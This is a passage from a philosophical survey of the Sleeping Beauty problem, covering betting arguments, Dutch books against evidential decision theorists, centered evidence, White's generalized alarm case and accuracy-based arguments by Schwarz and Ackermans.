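The causal thirder and the evidential halfer both arrive at the break-even price, the first by counting tails twice in her credence and the second by counting it twice in the payoff. An evidential thirder counts it twice in both places, so she offers too little. Rachael Briggs proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both safe from Dutch books, provided that all of Beauty's wakings give her the same information. So we can't infer Beauty's credence from her bets unless we first decide which decision theory she should follow.

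Some philosophers, such as Wolfgang Schwarz in his blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, argue that even a causal halfer who is vulnerable to a Dutch book need not be irrational. Draper and Pust's argument against Lewisian halfers avoids this issue, because Beauty makes only two bets, the second after she hears that it is Monday. On Sunday she might pay 15 for a ticket that pays 30 on tails. On Monday her credence in heads rises to 2/3, so she might pay 20 for a ticket that pays 30 on heads. She then loses 5 however the coin lands. Evidential reasoning doesn't prevent this loss, but a double halfer avoids it because her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

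Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, shows that the evidential halfer's safety does not last once her wakings differ. In this version Beauty always wakes on both days, without remembering Monday on Tuesday, and sees the colour of her room. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. Another makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday the bookmaker sells her a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin gives grey. In every white or black room he sells her one for 24 that pays 33 if it gives "opposite". Each column below has a probability of 1/4:

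| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday | none | +9 | +9 | none |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Three columns remain, each with exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders should both assign each a probability of 1/3. If Beauty is a causal decision theorist, she expects the ticket to pay 2/3 × 33 = 22, which is less than its price, so she refuses it. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she reasons that if she buys in a white room, she surely buys in a black one too. She would then gain 18 in the two columns that contain both colours and lose 24 in the other. Her expected gain is 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she buys. The same reasoning leads her to buy in a black room.

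Her mistake is easiest to see in the last column, where buying in a black room costs her money. She ignores that column because being in a white room rules it out. She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this denial implausible. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too.

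Since halfers and thirders have the same credences in this case, Conitzer attributes the problem to evidential decision theory. The case still deprives halfers of their neatest answer to Hitchcock, but they can keep to whichever betting plan looked best on Sunday. That plan rules out the waking tickets in both books, and it can never guarantee a loss, because refusing every ticket costs nothing. But a Beauty who follows it doesn't use her waking credence, so her bets support neither 1/2 nor 1/3.

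### One question or two

Some people think both answers are right. Quanta Magazine's *Why Sleeping Beauty Is Lost in Time* (2016) describes halfers as counting experiments and thirders as counting awakenings, and concludes that they must be solving different problems. The idea comes from Groisman, who holds that "the coin landed heads" refers to an event only when we specify an experimental setup.

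Groisman's example is a machine that tosses a fair coin many times. After each heads it puts one green ball in a box, and after each tails it puts in two red ones. The probability that a toss adds a green ball is 1/2, while the probability that a ball picked at random from the full box is green is 1/3. These are different events, so the two numbers don't conflict. Groisman says Beauty can likewise give 1/2 to the coin landing heads under the setup of tossing, and 1/3 to her present waking being a heads-waking under the setup of waking. He takes the researchers' question to be about her waking, so in practice he sides with the thirders. He thinks bets at each waking also belong to the setup of waking.

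The main objection is that Beauty knows that the coin landed heads if and only if this is a heads-waking, so it is hard to see how she could rationally be more confident of one than the other. If she bet by both credences, she would pay 1/2 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads, and sell for 1/3 a ticket that pays 1 if this is a heads-waking. The tickets always pay out together, so she would lose 1/6 at every waking.

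Luna (2020), in *Sleeping Beauty: Exploring a Neglected Solution*, takes this objection seriously but still defends the split. Luna suggests that a claim about ordinary possible worlds and a claim about centered worlds may belong to probability spaces that cannot be combined. If so, the rule that claims known to be equivalent deserve equal credence can fail. This is a major concession to make to keep both answers. Elga's derivation uses that rule to move from H1 to heads, and Luna notes that Groisman also follows it in later work.

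The forum post *Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough for Sleeping Beauty* (2024) points out that, unlike a ball from the box, Beauty's waking is not picked at random from the results of many tosses. A single toss fixes when she wakes. If the machine tossed once and then drew one ball, green would come up half the time, as halfers say. Thirders would want it to draw twice after tails, because Beauty then wakes twice, so the two sides would again disagree about whether to count runs or wakings.

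## Whether waking up is evidence about the coin

The simple argument for one half depends on the principle that a person's credence in a claim should change only when she gains or loses evidence that bears on it. Karlander and Spectre, in *Sleeping Beauty Meets Monday* (2010), call their version the *No New Evidence Principle* and count noticing a mistake in one's reasoning as evidence too. If a detective thought last night that the butler was probably guilty, and has since learned nothing and forgotten nothing, she should still think so this morning.

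Elga grants that Beauty's credence drops without new information, but by "information" he means only evidence that rules out possible worlds. So although his view seems to break the principle, Beauty could still have gained evidence of another kind. Several thirders think her new evidence is that she is awake *today*.

### "This day is a waking day"

Beauty knows on Sunday that she will wake on Monday, so waking on Monday seems to give her no new information. Karlander and Spectre start from a version with two coins, in which waking does give her new information. If the main coin lands tails, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. If it lands heads, she wakes on only one of those days, and a second coin decides which. On Sunday, then, she can't be sure of waking on either day. When she wakes, she learns that the present day is one on which she wakes. She could not have known this on Sunday,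 even though she still can't tell whether the day is Monday or Tuesday.

In the original experiment Monday is certain to be a waking day and Tuesday is not. Beauty can't tell which of them she is in, so for all she knows, her being awake now depended on the coin. Karlander and Spectre think she should take this possibility into account, and that Bayes' rule tells her how. Let "this day" name whichever day it is, and leave out for a moment that she is awake. Tails then has a probability of 1/2, and this day is equally likely to be Monday or Tuesday. If the coin landed tails, this day is certainly a waking day. If it is Monday, it is also certainly a waking day, and if it is Tuesday, the chance is 1/2. So

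P(tails | this is a waking day) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3,

which leaves 1/3 for heads.

Beauty can't reach one third by doing the same calculation on Sunday. She could use the name "L" for her last waking day, whether that turns out to be Monday or Tuesday. But L is a waking day by definition, so both terms in the denominator are 1/2 × 1, and the answer stays at 1/2. "This day" is different because Beauty picks it out just by being in it, and it might have been a day on which she slept.

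The dispute is over the credence of 1/2 that Beauty gives to its being Monday before she takes her waking into account. If that credence is *p*, the formula gives tails a probability of 1/(1 + *p*), so a halfer who accepts the rest of the calculation needs *p* to be 1. A better option for the halfer is to deny that Beauty has any such credence. To have it, Beauty must treat "heads and Tuesday" as a live possibility, but in that situation she is asleep and isn't wondering about anything. Joel Pust has objected to a similar thirder argument on the same ground.

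Karlander and Spectre answer with a case in which Beauty is awake on both days, with her memory of Monday erased before Tuesday. A bell rings at six in the evening on Monday however the coin landed, and on Tuesday only if it landed tails. During the afternoon, she should give 1/4 to each combination of day and outcome. If she then hears the bell, she can rule out the combination of heads and Tuesday, and her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Few halfers would object to this. Karlander and Spectre say that waking in the original case rules out that combination just as the bell does, and that our inability to reason while asleep is an accident of human biology.

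They also suggest that Beauty could start from her Sunday credence in "today is a waking day", which is close to zero. This is less convincing, because on Sunday "today" means Sunday.

### Evidence that can only point one way

Waking up still differs from hearing the bell. If Beauty listens for the bell and hears nothing, she knows that the coin landed heads, but she can't get the corresponding evidence while asleep. It seems suspicious that she can gain evidence against heads but never for it, since she could then predict on Sunday which way her credence would move.

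Russell (2020), in *Sleeping Beauty’s Evidence*, argues that evidence can be one-sided in this way. Suppose a man would love to learn that he is popular but couldn't bear to learn otherwise. He asks a friend who knows the truth to wake him tonight only if he is popular. If he finds himself awake, he has excellent evidence that he is popular, but he can't find himself asleep. If one member of a complete set of alternatives counts against a claim, the probability calculus guarantees that another counts in its favour, but there may be nobody awake to learn the other one.

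Russell also has an argument that avoids the disputed credence. In it, you wake up with no idea where you are or what day it is. You learn that it is Monday or Tuesday and that someone has tossed a fair coin. Each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4, and you are awake in all of them. You then learn that you don't wake on Tuesday if the coin lands heads. That removes one combination and leaves heads with a probability of 1/3. Beauty has all of this evidence on Monday, although she learned the rule about Tuesday on Sunday. If the order in which she learned the evidence doesn't affect what it supports as a whole, she doesn't need a credence from before she woke.

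A halfer now has to find further evidence that moves the probability back up to 1/2. Russell thinks there might be some, if a person's evidence includes what she really observes and remembers as well as how things seem to her. Beauty's memory is sound on Monday, so she might then already know from it what day it is, and waking would be no evidence about the coin. But that would make her certain it is Monday, as Hawley proposes, and would not help Lewis.

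Spectre later returned to the two-coin experiment in *Too clever by halving* (Button, Rothschild and Spectre 2024), which argues that halfers have to answer 1/2 there as well, since it differs from the original only in that the single waking after heads may fall on Tuesday instead of Monday. But suppose the researchers tell Beauty it is Monday. On Sunday she gave 1/2 to waking twice, 1/4 to waking only on Monday and 1/4 to waking only on Tuesday. The last of these is now impossible, so her credence in heads should be (1/4) / (3/4), or 1/3. By the same reasoning, it should be 1/3 if they tell her it is Tuesday. Since it should be 1/3 whichever day they name, it should already be 1/3 before they tell her.

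This is awkward for double halfers, because the compartmentalized rule agrees that Beauty's credence in heads should become 1/3 on hearing either day. A Lewisian halfer can avoid this by updating instead from Beauty's waking credences, which are 1/4 in each of the four situations. Her credence in heads then stays at 1/2 on hearing either day. But she has now ruled out one of the two ways the coin could have landed heads and none of the ways it could have landed tails, yet she is exactly as confident of heads as she was on Sunday.

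### White's unreliable alarm

Halfers have a good argument on their side too. White (2006), in *The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, supposes that the researchers don't wake Beauty themselves but switch on a device that wakes her with chance *c* each time. They switch it on once after heads and twice after tails. If *c* is 1, this is the original experiment. If *c* is lower, she might sleep through the whole thing, so waking up is news by anyone's standards. The chance that she wakes at least once is *c* after heads and 1 − (1 − c)², or 2c − c², after tails. Updating on "I woke at least once" gives

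P(heads | woke at least once) = c / (c + 2c − c²) = 1/(3 − c).

Elga's derivation instead gives 1/3 whatever the value of *c*, because neither of its steps depends on *c*. If the coin landed tails, the device had the same chance of waking her on each day, so Monday and Tuesday are still equally likely. If it is Monday, the researchers have not yet tossed the fair coin, so heads still has an even chance.

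| Chance *c* that the device works | Heads, updating on "I woke at least once" | Heads, by Elga's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| 0.1 | 0.345 | 1/3 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 1/3 | 1/3 |

White thinks the right-hand column can't be correct. A second try at waking Beauty barely raises her chance of waking if the device nearly always works, but almost doubles it if the device nearly always fails. So her waking should count more strongly for tails when *c* is small. The problem looks worse if the researchers use the device on 25 days after tails and *c* is 0.1. Beauty's chance of waking at all is then 0.1 after heads and more than 0.9 after tails, yet a thirder gives heads the same credence as if she were certain to wake either way.

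Horgan (2007), in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, replies that White has left out some of Beauty's evidence. Beauty knows that she woke *today*, which is stronger than knowing that she woke at least once. Before taking this into account, she gives 1/4 to each combination of day and outcome. The probability that a given combination holds and she wakes today is then c/4 for H1, T1 and T2, and zero for heads and Tuesday. The total is 3c/4, so her credence in heads is (c/4) / (3c/4), or 1/3, and *c* cancels out. A poor device makes waking today less likely by the same factor in all three situations, so it doesn't favour any of them. The same is true with 25 days, where a thirder starts from a credence in heads of only 1/26.

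This seems to me a complete answer to White's point about variation, if we grant Horgan his starting credences. Those credences include 1/4 for heads and Tuesday, so Pust's objection applies here too. Horgan also concedes that White's case is a serious problem for thirders who agree with Elga that Beauty learns nothing relevant in the original experiment. If "I woke today" isn't evidence when *c* is 1, it is hard to explain why a Beauty with a faulty device should update on anything stronger than "I woke at least once".

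Dorr wrote the skylight case in reply to White. With *n* kinds of weather, the answer in that case is n/(3n − 1). This is White's own formula with *c* equal to 1/n, because each waking has one chance in *n* of happening in drizzle. If White accepts that the answer can depend on the alarm, he should also accept that it can depend on the variety of the weather.

Dorr also explains how a thirder can account for the constant 1/3. As the number of kinds of weather grows, Beauty's evidence about what the world is like increasingly favours tails. But she also has self-locating evidence, which can offset this, just as something you hear may count against a claim that something you see supports. So it's a mistake to expect her total evidence to follow one kind alone.

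Updating only on "somebody has this evidence at least once" has another bad consequence, which Dorr credits to Nick Bostrom. Suppose two theories both imply that the universe is so large that every possible human experience occurs somewhere. Then on both theories it is certain that someone will see any given result, so no observation could help us choose between them. White could restrict his method to small worlds, but he would need to give a reason for the restriction.

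Dorr, however, thinks 1/3 is exactly right only if the expected amount of conscious, rational life in the universe doesn't depend on the coin. If Beauty knew that she was the only rational being and that tails would double her conscious life, her credence in heads on waking should be 1/2. In ordinary cases the departure from 1/3 is negligible.

### The most accurate way to update

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, rejects the assumption, shared by everyone so far, that Beauty should believe what her evidence supports. Schwarz agrees with thirders that her evidence on Monday supports heads to degree 1/3, but argues that her credence should be 1/2.

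The argument judges a way of updating by how accurate Beauty can expect it to make her, based on her Sunday credences. Accuracy is a score for how close credences are to the truth. Schwarz uses scores on which a person always expects her own credences to do better than any others.

If Beauty considers only Monday morning, the best plan is to wake up certain that it is Monday, with credence 1/2 in heads, as Hawley proposes. But after tails she will have the same credences again on Tuesday, when they will be badly wrong. Schwarz thinks both mornings should count, even if the coin lands heads, because what is rational for Beauty can't depend on a result she knows nothing about.

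It remains to decide how much weight each morning gets. Schwarz *averages* the two tails mornings, so that heads and tails have the same total weight. One could also *add* their scores, which gives tails twice as much weight. The best credences are simply proportional to the weights:

| | H1 | T1 | T2 | Best credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the mornings | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
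| Add the mornings up | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The whole dispute recurs in the choice between averaging and adding. To argue for averaging, Schwarz imagines a machine that scans and destroys a sleeping man, then rebuilds him on one moon if a coin lands heads and on two moons if it lands tails. If he adds, he wakes up with credence 2/3 in tails. By the same reasoning, anyone unsure about a theory on which people constantly split into copies should grow more confident in it as time passes, without any evidence. That looks wrong, but a thirder can accept averaging for copies and reject it for Beauty, because after heads there is no second man, whereas Beauty still exists on Tuesday, though she is asleep.

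An opponent can also follow Schwarz in rejecting the argument's starting point, *evidentialism*, which says that present evidence alone settles what a person should believe. Schwarz lets the person's earlier credences count as well. This explains rather well why the two sides talk past each other, because halfers usually ask how Beauty should carry her Sunday credences forward, while thirders ask what her evidence supports now. But it is strange to tell Beauty that her evidence makes tails twice as likely as heads and that she should still consider them equally likely.

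Ackermans found a more specific problem. Philosophers describe the drug in slightly different ways, and nobody had thought that the differences mattered. They matter a lot to Schwarz's averages:

| When Beauty loses her memory | Credence in heads, by averaging |
|---|---|
| Monday night, only after tails (Schwarz) | 1/2 |
| Monday night, whatever the coin does (Lewis) | 1/3 |
| After every waking (Elga) | 3/7 |

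If a drug makes Beauty forget Monday even after heads, her latest memories when she wakes on Wednesday are from Sunday. Wednesday then counts as another morning whose probability comes directly from her Sunday credences, and it gets half of the probability that H1 had. H1, T1 and T2 then have 1/4 each, so the answer is 1/3. On Elga's version, Wednesday gets a share after tails as well. Yet the drug makes no difference to anything Beauty could notice on Monday or Tuesday, and she always knows when it is Wednesday.

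Ackermans makes the same point with a case in which Beauty wakes on a million mornings after tails and learns the date at once on all but the first two. Averaging over all the mornings gives those two almost no weight, so by this rule she should be 99.9998 per cent sure of heads on either of them. Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over mornings that Beauty can't tell apart, which gives 1/2 for all three versions of the drug.

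### If Beauty dreams

The dream argument, which Ackermans aims at Lewis's original position, makes the disputed credence one that Beauty actually holds. Suppose she has a lucid dream, one in which she knows she is dreaming, early on Monday and another early on Tuesday, however the coin lands. The researchers always erase her memory of Monday, so she can't tell in the dream which day it is.

1. While she dreams, her credence in heads is 1/2, because she has learned nothing relevant since Sunday.
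2. She gives some credence to its being Tuesday with the coin landing heads. So her credence *x* that it is Monday and the coin lands heads is less than 1/2.
3. When the researchers wake her, she rules out heads and Tuesday and conditionalizes. Her credence in heads becomes x / (x + 1/2), which is less than 1/2.

If she also thinks the two days equally likely and independent of the coin, *x* is 1/4 and the result is 1/3. But the first three steps alone are a problem for Lewis, because he treats "I am awake today" as irrelevant to the coin and also conditionalizes on news about what day it is, and a Beauty who has dreamt can't do both.

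Lewisian halfers can't easily reject step 2. If Beauty were certain in her dream that it was Monday, she would learn nothing when later told that it is Monday, so her credence in heads could never rise to Lewis's 2/3. Step 3 is open to an objection that Darren Bradley raised against an earlier argument of Dorr's. Perhaps a person may conditionalize on evidence only if she could also have learned its opposite, and Beauty can't wake up and learn that she is still asleep.

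Ackermans replies with an example. Suppose you know it is June but not the date. Somebody tosses a coin and will kill you in five seconds if it lands heads, unless it is June 1. Five seconds later you are alive. You could never have learned that you were dead, but you should surely be very confident that the coin landed tails. Conditionalizing would give tails a credence of 30/31. The rule that would save Lewis's view instead moves all your credence in heads onto June 1 and leaves tails at 1/2.

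The best reply for a Lewisian is that the Beauty of the original story doesn't dream. Ackermans answers that remembering a dream gives her no information about the coin, so her evidence on waking is the same with or without one, and her credence should be the same too. That inference assumes evidentialism, which a halfer who follows Schwarz rejects. So the charge that Lewisian halfing is inconsistent is too strong if Beauty doesn't dream. The halfer still has to explain why her credence should differ from what it would be if she had dreamt, when she can work out exactly what that would be.

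The argument does not apply to Schwarz's own version of the experiment, in which the researchers use the drug only after tails. After heads, Beauty would remember Monday in her Tuesday dream. If she dreams without such memories, she can already rule out that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday, so waking gives her no further evidence.

For the other versions, the repaired averaging rule at least gives a halfer an answer, since it recommends 1/3 to a Beauty who dreams and 1/2 to one who doesn't. But it counts only the credences she has on first waking. If accuracy is what matters, she should presumably also care about the credences she will have a few minutes later, after the researchers tell her that it is Monday. Ackermans gives the later credences the same weight and measures error by the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth. The best credence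 in heads on waking is then about 0.42, rather than 1/3 or 1/2.
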